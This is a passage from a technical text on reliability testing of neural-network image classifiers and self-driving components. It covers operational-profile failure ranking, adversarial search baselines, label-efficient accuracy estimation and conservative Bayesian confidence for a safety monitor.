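The chosen seeds are more common and much more fragile. But the product of density and indicator doesn't measure a region's contribution to the overall failure rate, because two images whose indicators differ by a factor of two can have local failure rates that differ by a factor of a million. The chosen MNIST seeds lie in common regions, yet random noise would typically make the network fail there once in four billion tries. A safer method would be to treat the ranking as a shortlist, measure the local failure rates of its images by multilevel splitting, and then rank them again.

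When Huang and colleagues grouped the SVHN codes into clusters, the clusters had almost nothing to do with the digits in the images. Their agreement score was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for MNIST. A house number with a high density may therefore be one with a common background colour. The method also assumes that future inputs will have the same mix as the training images. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to allow for changes in the distribution.

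The search looks for changes that turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so mistakes on unaltered images get little attention. The CIFAR-10 networks misclassify 12% of test images without added noise. Huang and colleagues also tried DeepGini, an existing method that picks the images on which the network is least certain. The density at these images was about half that of random images for MNIST and a seventh for CelebA. These images may be less common, but the network is more likely to misclassify them without added noise, so an engineer would want them in the ranking too.

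### Searching for failures that look natural

A genetic algorithm searches around each seed, starting with 1,000 copies of the image, each with different random noise. It favours the copies closest to failing, swaps half of the pixels between pairs of these copies, randomly alters some more, and repeats this for up to 500 rounds. Each colour value may change by at most 0.03 to 0.1 of its range, again depending on the distance between classes in the collection.

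Once most copies are failures, the algorithm also rewards similarity to the original, measured by the mean squared difference between pixels. If failures are no longer the majority, it searches only for failures again. A simpler version that pursued both goals from the start ended up with no failures when similarity was weighted heavily. The two-step version kept about 60% of the copies failing.

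"Natural" here means only that an image is hard to distinguish from the original. A longer exposure can brighten every colour value in a photograph by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than three times the CIFAR-10 limit, so the search excludes it, although cameras produce such photographs every day. A pattern of tiny changes can also be invisible to people yet very unlikely to arise by chance. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative risk estimate for cases where the distribution of such changes is unknown.

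An input can also look plausible to a computer but wrong to a person. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five generators with 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs as valid, but the inputs did not always keep their expected label. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, warn that simple distance measures often miss what people notice. They also failed to adapt one generator's variational autoencoder to the 300 × 300 photographs of ImageNet-1K. The largest images in the hierarchical study were 64 × 64, so its density model may be similarly hard to adapt to images from a car's camera.

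### Comparison with other searches

Huang and colleagues compared their method with PGD and with coverage-guided testing, which alters images to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. On CIFAR-10, with each method's usual seeds, the results were:

| Method | Seeds with a failure nearby | Distance from the originals (FID) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 96 | 9 seconds |
| Coverage-guided testing | 15% | 88 | 6,678 seconds |
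| Hierarchical method | 100% | 66 | 709 seconds |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images using features that a trained network extracts, and lower values mean the sets are more similar. The hierarchical method makes changes that are less visible than PGD's, but it takes about 76 times as long. Unlike PGD, it needs only the classifier's outputs.

Much of the hierarchical search's success comes from its choice of seeds. On MNIST, PGD found a failure close to the seed for 42% of random seeds and 79% of the chosen ones, while the hierarchical search did so for 68% of the chosen seeds. On CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, the hierarchical search found nearby failures for 87% of its seeds and PGD for 46%, but PGD started from random images.

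Two other baselines take account of the data distribution in simpler ways. One, from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), filters out generated images that look unlike the training data. The other draws new images directly from the latent space. On MNIST, the hierarchical method's failures differed from the seeds by 0.08 on average, within the limit of 0.1, while the failures from these two baselines differed by 0.92 and 0.56. Changes that large can alter the correct label. In one example, a "7" became what looks like a "1", so a network that classifies it as "1" is correct.

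Newer generators don't necessarily use frequencies. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, encode a seed image, move its code part of the way towards that of an image from another class, and decode the result. They measure success by the number and diversity of failures, speed, and similarity to the seed. They choose the other class with equal probability and count any change in the network's answer as a failure, though they note that such a change isn't always a real error. The method is useful for finding weaknesses, but a developer would still need an operational profile to decide which to fix first.

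### Gains and losses from retraining

To test whether the failures help to improve a network, Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 points from the fitted density and searched around them with each method. They then retrained the networks with the resulting failures added to the training data. For the evaluation, they generated new natural-looking failures around the same 10,000 points. The original networks got all of these wrong by design. The SVHN networks started with a test accuracy of 94.9%:

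| Failures added | New failures corrected, hierarchical | Test accuracy, hierarchical | New failures corrected, PGD | Test accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51.2% | 93.9% | 46.4% | 93.3% |
| 5,000 | 86.9% | 88.7% | 72.9% | 81.4% |
| 50,000 | 91.3% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 63.8% |

The gains on MNIST were larger, and test accuracy fell less. With 500 added failures, the hierarchical method corrected 89.7% of the new ones and PGD corrected 46.3%. The hierarchical method's test accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.5%.

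The evaluation favours the hierarchical method because the new failures are the kind it produces. With 50,000 added failures, the training and evaluation examples also lie around the same points. The result with 5,000 added failures is more convincing because those failures came from only 1,000 of the 10,000 points.

The loss of accuracy matters more. Suppose a share q of the images in use resemble the generated failures and the rest resemble the test images. With 50,000 added failures, the SVHN networks' error rate falls by 91.3 percentage points on the first group and rises by 14.3 points on the second. The overall error rate falls only if q is above 14.3 / (14.3 + 91.3), or 13.5%. With 500 added failures, q has to be above 1.9%.

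Random pixel noise typically causes failures in only 0.03% of tries around the chosen SVHN seeds, and in far fewer around others. A few very fragile images could raise the average, but probably not enough to bring q near 1.9%. Retraining probably made these networks less reliable under the operational profile.

*PRBench*, a more recent benchmark of 229 trained networks, also raises doubts about how much the choice of failures matters. In most cases, ordinary worst-case adversarial training did better against random disturbances than methods designed to resist them, though it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The benchmark tests changes around an image, so it doesn't show whether starting from common images helps.

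*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives extreme examples less weight during adversarial training. The weight is proportional to exp(−c · loss), where the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is and c is a constant. With c = 1, if two examples have losses of 1 and 3, they get 88% and 12% of the weight. This weighting consistently improved robustness to random disturbances. The method doesn't use the operational profile, but a developer could also multiply each weight by the image's probability under that profile.

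*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways of choosing which images to label, in 1,640 experimental settings. Methods designed to choose images for retraining did worse at that task than other methods, and the results varied considerably with the number of images. A good ranking of failures may therefore be a poor guide to which images to retrain on.

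The effect of retraining can also vary from round to round. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Faddi and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 network through repeated adversarial retraining, and notes that accuracy can fall and then recover. The reassessment at the end of each loop should therefore use fresh images from the profile, including kinds that the network handled well before, because checking only the repaired failures would miss any new ones.

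### Ranking by frequency and harm

The weighted sum for the overall failure rate also gives a ranking. A region contributes its probability times its local failure rate, and a developer can multiply this by the harm that a failure there would cause. Take two failures, A and B:

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the region | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Local failure rate | 0.4 | 0.02 |
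| Contribution to the failure rate | 0.0000004 | 0.00002 |
| Relative harm | 100 | 1 |
| Contribution weighted by harm | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |

A search for the most fragile region would pick A, but B causes fifty times as many failures. A failure in B might be labelling a van as a truck, and one in A might be labelling a person lying on the road as a shadow. If a failure in A is a hundred times as harmful as one in B, A does twice as much expected damage and ranks first. The order changes at a ratio of fifty, so a rough estimate of harm is often enough.

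Ranking failures by frequency alone is reasonable for reliability, but it puts rare, severe failures low on the list. The hierarchical method has no term for harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) acknowledges that its model also leaves out how the consequences of misclassification vary with the scenario.

The order also depends on how the inputs are divided into regions. If a developer splits B's region into 100 equal parts, each part contributes 0.0000002, half as much as A, so B drops down the list even though the classifier hasn't changed. Developers should therefore group failures with the same cause before ranking them. The 2026 comparison of selection methods also groups failures, counting each cluster of similar misclassified inputs as one fault.

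Rare regions are also the hardest to rank, because density estimates are least reliable there. A log of 100,000 independent images has about a 90% chance of containing none from A's region. With no such image in the log, the 95% upper limit on the region's probability is about 0.00003, thirty times the assumed value. At that limit, A's harm-weighted contribution would be sixty times B's. If the true probability were 0.0000001, A's contribution would be a fifth of B's. Kernel density estimation can't determine which failure ranks higher, because its estimate in such a region depends mostly on the bandwidth. Zhao notes a related problem with language models, where deployment records can be sparse for important groups of tasks.

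For failures that could do serious harm, a cautious developer can rank by the upper limit instead of the best estimate. Weather archives or accident investigators may also help narrow the range. Reserving part of the testing budget for rare conditions also makes sense, because a method that selects seeds by density will seldom reach them. CIT4DNN, for example, generates rare inputs by systematically combining features in the latent space. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) argues that these inputs may not expose a network's weaknesses. They can still be used to estimate failure rates in regions where ordinary test sets have almost no images.

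### Attackers

An attacker who knows about failure A can create its conditions on purpose, so the region's probability of one in a million under the operational profile no longer matters. The attack succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 2% for B, so the attacker would prefer A, even though the frequency ranking puts it last.

Zhao and colleagues exclude attackers from their definition of operational adversarial examples, which matches how Zhao's guide separates security from ordinary operation. This is a fair limit on their claim, but a car on a public road needs protection against both attacks and failures in ordinary operation.

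Adding attacks to the profile as one more condition works poorly. If one input in 100,000 were an attack and 90% of them succeeded, attacks would add 0.000009 to the failure rate, less than half of B's contribution. But the number of attacks could rise sharply once a weakness became known, and attackers would switch to another weakness after a repair. Developers therefore need a separate list for security, ranked by how easily someone could carry out each attack and how much harm it would do. A worst-case search such as PGD is suitable for that list if it considers only changes an attacker could make.

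## Unlabelled operational images: estimating accuracy with few labels

A fleet in service records millions of images, but labelling them is expensive. Suppose its engineers pick 10,000 at random from everyday driving. Conditions appear in this pool roughly as often as they do in use, so it can stand in for the operational profile, and the engineers don't have to list the conditions or fit a density. If people labelled the whole pool, the share of images the component got wrong would be a direct estimate of λ. The methods below estimate that share from a few hundred labels.

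Most of these methods use the network's confidence score, the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class, to choose images. The score serves as a belief about where the network fails, like an expert's, but it comes from the network itself. It only affects which images people label, so a misleading score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it systematically up or down.

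### Dividing 200 labels

Suppose the network has high confidence on 90% of the pool and fails on 1% of those images. It has low confidence on the other 10% and fails on 30% of them. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. If a tester estimates this rate by labelling 200 images chosen at random, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.039 × 0.961 / 200), or 1.37 percentage points.

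The tester can instead use stratified sampling, as in the section on automatic trains, with the two confidence groups in place of weather conditions. The variance of the result is

Σ W² · p(1 − p) / n

where W is a group's share, p its failure rate and n its number of labels. Neyman allocation minimises this variance. Here it gives 132 labels to the high-confidence group and 68 to the low-confidence group, and the standard error falls to 0.96 points. A simple random sample would need 409 labels to do as well.

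| High- and low-confidence labels | Standard error (points) | Expected failures found | Standard error if both groups fail on 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 200 | 1.37 | 8 | 1.37 |
| 180 and 20 | 1.22 | 8 | 1.37 |
| 132 and 68 | 0.96 | 22 | 1.53 |
| 50 and 150 | 1.32 | 46 | 2.47 |

Putting 150 labels into the low-confidence group finds the most failures, but leaves only 50 for the images that make up 90% of use. If confidence is unrelated to failure (last column), the proportional split of 180 and 20 does no worse than simple sampling, but splits that put more labels into the low-confidence group do.

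As with the trains, the best split depends on failure rates that nobody knows before labelling, a problem that *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also notes. The algorithm in *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates its estimates as labels come in, so it doesn't need a separate first round of tests. It draws plausible values for how much the results vary in each group from its current probability distribution, and uses them to decide where the next labels should go. An engineer who knows the network could also supply a first guess.

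### Unequal selection probabilities

A tester can also give every image its own chance of selection. Let N be the number of images in the pool, n the number of labels, and πᵢ the probability that a draw picks image i. If zᵢ is 1 when the network gets image i wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ zᵢ / (N πᵢ)

where the sum covers the images drawn. Image i comes up with probability πᵢ and then contributes zᵢ/πᵢ, so its average contribution per draw is πᵢ · zᵢ/πᵢ = zᵢ. Over the whole pool these contributions add up to the number of failures, and dividing by N gives the failure rate. This works for any set of probabilities, provided that none of them is zero.

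Suppose, in the example, that each low-confidence image is five times as likely to be picked for labelling as each high-confidence one. About 11.4% of the labelled images will then be failures, far above the true 3.9%. After the division, each high-confidence failure counts as 1.4 failures and each low-confidence one as 0.28, and the average is 3.9% again. The standard error is 0.99 points, almost as low as with the best split.

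Very small sampling probabilities can make the estimate unstable. Suppose πᵢ is proportional to one minus the confidence, which averages 0.05 over the pool. A failure on an image with 99.95% confidence then counts as 0.05 / 0.0005 = 100 failures. With 200 labels, this image raises the estimated failure rate by 50 percentage points. The estimate is still correct on average, because most samples miss such images and come out slightly too low, but a tester has only one sample, which may be far off. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, guard against this by making a small share of the draws uniformly at random. If that share is 10%, no failure can count as more than 10.

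### Results from 2026

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods by dividing the pool into groups, giving each group labels in proportion to its size, and favouring uncertain images within each group. The table shows the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of each method, so a value of 2 means the method needs about half as many labels for the same error.

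| Data | Labels | Groups only | Unequal probabilities only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| MNIST | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Breast cancer records | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |

The MNIST network fails on only 1% of images, and its uncertainty scores evidently identify most of those failures. With 100 labels, the combined method's typical error was 0.33 points, compared with about 1 point for simple sampling. The CIFAR-10 network fails on 19% of images, and the gain is much smaller. Grouping MNIST images by predicted digit didn't help. An adaptive method that adjusted its probabilities as labels came in did even better on MNIST, reaching 10.3 with 100 labels and 12.8 with 1,400.

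These gains may be optimistic. The selection probabilities are proportional to the uncertainty score raised to a power, and Marsigli and Lopez de Haro searched over a range of powers. The published examples use powers from 0.25 to 1, depending on the dataset. A tester starting without labels cannot know which power will work best.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use a second model to predict the label of every image in the pool. Suppose its predictions differ from the network's on 5% of the pool, but on 7% of a random sample that people have labelled. The sample probably contains too many difficult images, so the method subtracts a fraction of the two-point excess from the network's error rate on the sample. If that error rate is 4.9% and the fraction is one half, the estimate becomes 3.9%. The second model can be wrong about many labels without biasing the estimate, because the excess averages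 zero over repeated samples. The best fraction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of labels needed.

They tested this with 500 labels on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet. On both datasets, simple random sampling beat ordinary active testing, which favours images where a guide model predicts large errors, probably because the guide model predicted the errors poorly. The new method beat both of these sampling methods, except that one of its settings only matched random sampling on Tiny-ImageNet. The experiments estimated cross-entropy, a loss that also depends on the network's confidence, so the number of labels saved could differ for a plain failure rate.

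Gains can also be small. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which uses automatic scores to decide which texts people should judge, reports reductions in mean squared error of 3% and 7% in two cases.

In their benchmark of 15 selection methods, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing images as different from one another as possible estimated accuracy better than methods designed for the purpose. But they define the estimate as the plain accuracy on the selected images, which would be unfair to any method that oversamples failures and corrects for it afterwards. Selecting for diversity also doesn't usually give each image a known probability of selection, so a tester can't calculate a standard error in the usual way.

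### Studies from 2019 to 2024

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) started this line of work for neural networks in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. Their method chooses a small sample that resembles the pool in the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. It starts with 30 random images, then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's distribution of outputs closest to the pool's. Across 20 experiments with digits, road scenes and ImageNet photographs, the variance of the accuracy estimate was 0.38 to 0.71 times that of simple random sampling, so the method typically needed about half as many labels for the same precision.

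Li and colleagues also tried stratifying by confidence. The 80% of images with the highest confidence got 20% of the labels, and the next 10% and the last 10% got 40% each. For three well-trained digit classifiers, this cut the variance to 0.20 to 0.38 times that of simple sampling. They also trained three networks on data in which they had swapped the labels of two digits, such as 8 and 0. These networks were often confidently wrong, and the variance rose to 2.9 to 3.8 times that of simple sampling.

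Most of this increase comes from how the labels were divided among the groups. If the failure rate is the same in all three groups, the variance is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of simple sampling. With labels in proportion to group size, the ratio would be about 1. A tester who doubts the confidence scores should therefore stay close to a proportional split.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, objected that a representative sample from an accurate network contains hardly any failures for developers to learn from. Their method, DeepEST, picks most images by low confidence or by distance from the training data, and the rest at random. At each step, it estimates the number of failures in the pool by taking the newest result (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), dividing it by the probability of selecting that image, and adding the failures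 already found. It then averages these estimates.

One of the digit classifiers tested fails on 95 of 10,000 images. With 200 labels, simple sampling found about two of these failures and DeepEST guided by confidence found 45, but the confidence version's estimates were less precise than simple sampling's for all five networks. A version that combined confidence and distance found 12 failures on the digit classifier, and its estimates had about an eighth of the variance of simple sampling's. Across the five networks, its variance ranged from a seventeenth to twice that of simple sampling. Each comparison used 30 repetitions, so variance ratios between about a half and two could be due to chance.

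For the same digit classifier, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no failures, so the estimated accuracy was 100%. This is expected with 50 labels, because a random sample of that size misses every failure 62% of the time. When a sample contains no failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although 50 correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles from road images. They used 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels, with 30 repetitions each. With 200 labels and confidence as the guide, the average numbers of failures found were:

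| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 15 | 57 | 78 |
| Li's method (does not use confidence) | 16 | 56 | 70 |
| Stratified by confidence | 38 | 79 | 109 |
| Unequal probabilities | 70 | 107 | 144 |
| DeepEST | 81 | 109 | 136 |

The estimates themselves differed much less. In most comparisons, no method was significantly more precise than simple random sampling, and DeepEST and a two-stage method were usually less precise. With 200 labels, the standard error of simple random sampling works out at about 1.8 percentage points for the MNIST networks, 3.1 for CIFAR-10 and 3.4 for CIFAR-100. For the steering networks, the typical error ranged from 0.4% to 4.2%, depending on the method and the score that guided it. Stratified sampling ranked among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 summary comparisons, so it may have a real advantage that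 30 repetitions were too few to confirm.

### When the gain disappears

Many of the DeepSample networks were too inaccurate for confidence to help much. Suppose a network fails on 20% of the half of the pool where it is more confident and on 60% of the other half. Even the best allocation of labels between the halves reduces the variance of the accuracy estimate by only about 17%. Using confidence saves the most labels when failures are rare and concentrated among the uncertain images, as on MNIST.

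The saving is also small for very strict claims. To show that a network fails on at most one input in 10,000, a tester has to show that it rarely fails even on images where its confidence is high. If these images make up 90% of the pool, the earlier rule of thumb for failure-free tests gives 27,000 labels for them alone, compared with 30,000 for simple sampling.

The models in the experiments above classify whole images or predict a single number. An object detector instead attaches a confidence score to each object it finds, so a pedestrian it misses completely has no score. An image with one clearly visible car and one missed pedestrian could therefore end up in the high-confidence group. A second detector or a laser scanner might be better than confidence scores for identifying such images.

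*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that a network's accuracy on new images cannot, in general, be estimated without labelling some of them, however many there are. Two rules for the correct labels can agree on every training image and disagree on new ones. Training produces the same network in both cases, so we cannot tell which rule is right from the new images or the network's answers. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tries to estimate a detector's error rate from its training data and unlabelled radar echoes. Any such method has to assume something about how the new environment relates to the training environment.

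### Differences between the pool and later use

When operation differs from the training data, confidence becomes a worse guide to failures, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as the pool comes from operation. A change after the engineers have collected the pool is more serious, because the estimate then describes the old conditions and its standard error doesn't reflect the change. This limitation applies to both DeepEST and simple sampling. The extra failures DeepEST finds can help developers repair the network, but its weights still reproduce the old mix of images.

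The standard errors in this section include only the uncertainty from choosing which images to label. If the 10,000 images come from 100 drives and the failure rate varies between drives with a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of drives adds a standard error of 0.5 points. Labelling more images from the same drives can't reduce this error.

Each recorded image gives only one result, so these methods don't measure the local failure rate around it. This hardly affects the estimated average failure rate, because a random pool of images already contains typical noise.

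Like any log, the pool omits conditions that the fleet hasn't met yet. An engineer who knows about such a condition can collect images of it separately and weight the results by an expert's estimate of how often it occurs.

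## A driving-safety monitor: confidence from a partly stated prior

Choosing images well does little to reduce testing when a claim allows only very rare failures, because the tester still needs an enormous number of successes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average would still be 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Extrapolating from six programs, they estimated that finding just the last bug that keeps a program from meeting this target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

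*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains similar calculations for self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free tests in the first section, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

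In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for a time t₀ without failing. They put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000. An observer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe before testing that the program is that reliable.

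Engineers know something about a component before testing it, from its design, verification and earlier products, and they usually include this knowledge in the estimate as a prior. Here the prior is about how often the component fails, not how often each condition occurs.

### What a full prior adds

A complete prior has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more than most assessors can justify. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use three priors that all have a mean failure rate of 0.0001. The number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence in a rate of 0.0001 or less nevertheless differs almost sixfold:

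| Prior | Confidence in 0.0001 before testing | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 60% | 27,400 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% | 20,000 |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% | 4,800 |

An assessor who can defend the mean but not the shape of the curve has no grounds for choosing between these numbers. The shape can decide the result when the data contain no failures, but it would hardly matter if they contained many.

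### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.0001". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and to tests that include some failures.

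Call the target t, the assessor's prior confidence in it a, and the limit to be demonstrated b. Here t is 0.0001, a is 90%, and b is a looser limit of 0.001. A component with failure rate x gets through n independent inputs without failing with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. A sceptic who accepts the assessor's statement, but wants to keep confidence in b as low as possible, can spread the probability as follows:

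- The 90% has to lie between 0 and 0.0001. The sceptic puts all of it at 0.0001, where a clean run is least likely.
- The other 10% has to lie above 0.0001. Any of it between 0.0001 and 0.001 would support the claim, so the sceptic puts it all just above 0.001. Among the rates that break the limit, this one is the most likely to produce a clean run.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence after n failure-free inputs:

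confidence = a(1 − t)ⁿ / (a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ)

To reach a required confidence c, the tester needs

n ≥ ln( c(1 − a) / (a(1 − c)) ) / ln( (1 − t) / (1 − b) )

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the component meets the limit and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each clean input multiplies the odds by 0.9999 / 0.999, or about 1.0009, so 830 of them multiply the odds by 2.11, just enough to reach 19 to 1. Without a prior, the formula from the first section requires 2,995 clean inputs.

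The saving depends heavily on the 90%:

| Prior confidence in 0.0001 | Failure-free inputs for 95% confidence in 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Below about 56%, the conservative method requires more tests than the formula that uses no prior. This can happen because the 95% in that formula describes the test, not a belief about the component.

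The pattern is the same for road deaths. Zhao and colleagues set a target death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this target needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million.

The assessor also needs more clean inputs when the claimed limit is close to the target. For a limit of 0.00011, just above the target of 0.0001, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 75,000 clean inputs, compared with 27,000 without a prior. For a limit equal to the target, clean testing never raises confidence above 90%, and no amount of it supports a stricter claim, because the sceptic can always put the whole 90% at exactly 0.0001.

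### Where the 90% can come from

The assessor's statement is much stronger than the claim it supports. Starting from a uniform prior, a tester would need about 23,000 clean inputs to become 90% sure of a rate of 0.0001 or less. Those inputs would be far more than enough to support the claim of 0.001. The prior therefore saves testing only if the assessor's 90% confidence is based on evidence other than such tests.

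One source is the record of similar systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests taking the fraction of comparable systems, verified in a comparable way, that turned out to meet such a target after long operation, then lowering it somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. If all n earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

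They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product belongs with the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. It also requires knowing that each of the eight met the target. That is feasible for a failure rate of 0.0001, since a product in service soon processes enough inputs to reveal it, but not for a rate of one death in ten billion miles.

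Prior confidence can also come from the vehicle's design. A simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop may not need machine learning, so engineers can check it with conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues see such subsystems as a promising基础 for prior confidence, and simulation without failures can strengthen that confidence. This supports confidence in the whole car more than in its camera-based detector, because engineers have no comparable way to prove the detector's design correct.

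Quality standards are weaker evidence. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident in a failure rate of 0.001, partly because the developers had to satisfy a strict safety integrity level. A requirement shows what the developers aimed for. To turn it into a probability, the assessor needs to know how often products developed under that requirement have met it.

Someone still has to turn all this into a number. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad separate the target, which comes from the safety requirements, from the confidence that the component meets it, which is a judgement. They recommend formal elicitation, a structured way of questioning experts that records their reasons and tries to limit bias. For example, an interviewer can describe possible test results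 and ask how much each would surprise the expert. The NUREG-1150 studies of American nuclear power plants used formal elicitation where data were scarce.

If experts disagree about the prior confidence, the assessor can repeat the calculation with each defensible value. With a prior confidence of 80% instead of 90%, 830 clean inputs give 89% confidence in the limit. With 50%, they give only 68%.

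### A monitor with two ways to fail

Salako and Muhammad apply the method to a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor reviews each manoeuvre that the main driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. An unnecessary intervention is a false alarm, and allowing a dangerous manoeuvre is a miss.

Logs often don't show whether a failure was a false alarm or a miss. If the monitor lets a manoeuvre go ahead, later sensor data can show whether it was safe. If the monitor brakes, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example in which analysts find two false alarms and two misses in a log of 50,000 decisions. A less detailed log would show only that there were four failures.

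Let P be the probability of a false alarm per decision and Q the probability of a miss. The claim is that P + Q is at most b. If the log contains no failures, distinguishing the two types makes no difference, because the probability of n correct decisions is (1 − P − Q)ⁿ, which depends only on the sum. In that case, all four of the paper's theorems, which cover logs with and without failure types and two versions of the prior, give the same answer as the formula above.

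### After one failure

Suppose the assessor has just reached 95% confidence in the monitor when it misses a danger. The assessor wants to know how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence.

The answer depends on how low the failure rates could be. If the failure rate could be zero, the sceptic would put the 90% at zero, and a single failure would rule that rate out. The assessor therefore also states a floor, a lower limit on the failure rate of any real monitor. The table uses the same 90% and target of 0.0001 as before, with a floor of one in a million each for false alarms and misses.

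| Claimed limit | Correct decisions before the failure | Further decisions needed, type ignored | Further decisions needed, type known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 830 | 6,100 | 7,700 |
| 0.00011 | 75,000 | 9,500 | 470,000 |
| 0.000101 | 750,000 | 9,900 | 4.6 million |

In the last row, if the assessor ignores the type, the least favourable prior gives 90% probability to a failure rate of 0.0001 and 10% to a rate just above 0.000101. A failure is almost equally likely at either rate, so seeing one barely changes the odds, and about 10,000 correct decisions make up for it.

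If the assessor knows that the failure was a miss, the sceptic can instead assign the 90% to a good monitor that also fails at a rate of 0.0001, but almost always through false alarms, and misses a danger only once in a million decisions. The sceptic can assign the other 10% to a bad monitor that has almost the same total failure rate, but whose failures are nearly all misses. A miss is then about a hundred times as likely with the bad monitor as with the good one. Each correct decision favours the good monitor by only one part in a million, so it takes 4.6 million correct decisions to cancel the factor of a hundred.

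The two columns are close in the first row. Even if the assessor ignores the type of failure, the sceptic can assign the 90% to a monitor with the lowest permitted failure rate, for which a failure of either type would be very unlikely.

Salako and Muhammad use a much stricter target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, adapted for illustration from the study of road deaths, and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, the monitor needs about ten trillion more correct decisions if the assessor takes the type into account, a thousand times as many as if the assessor ignores it. The factor is so large because the claimed limit is by then within 1% of the target. For a limit a hundred times the target, the same formulas give a difference of only about 5%.

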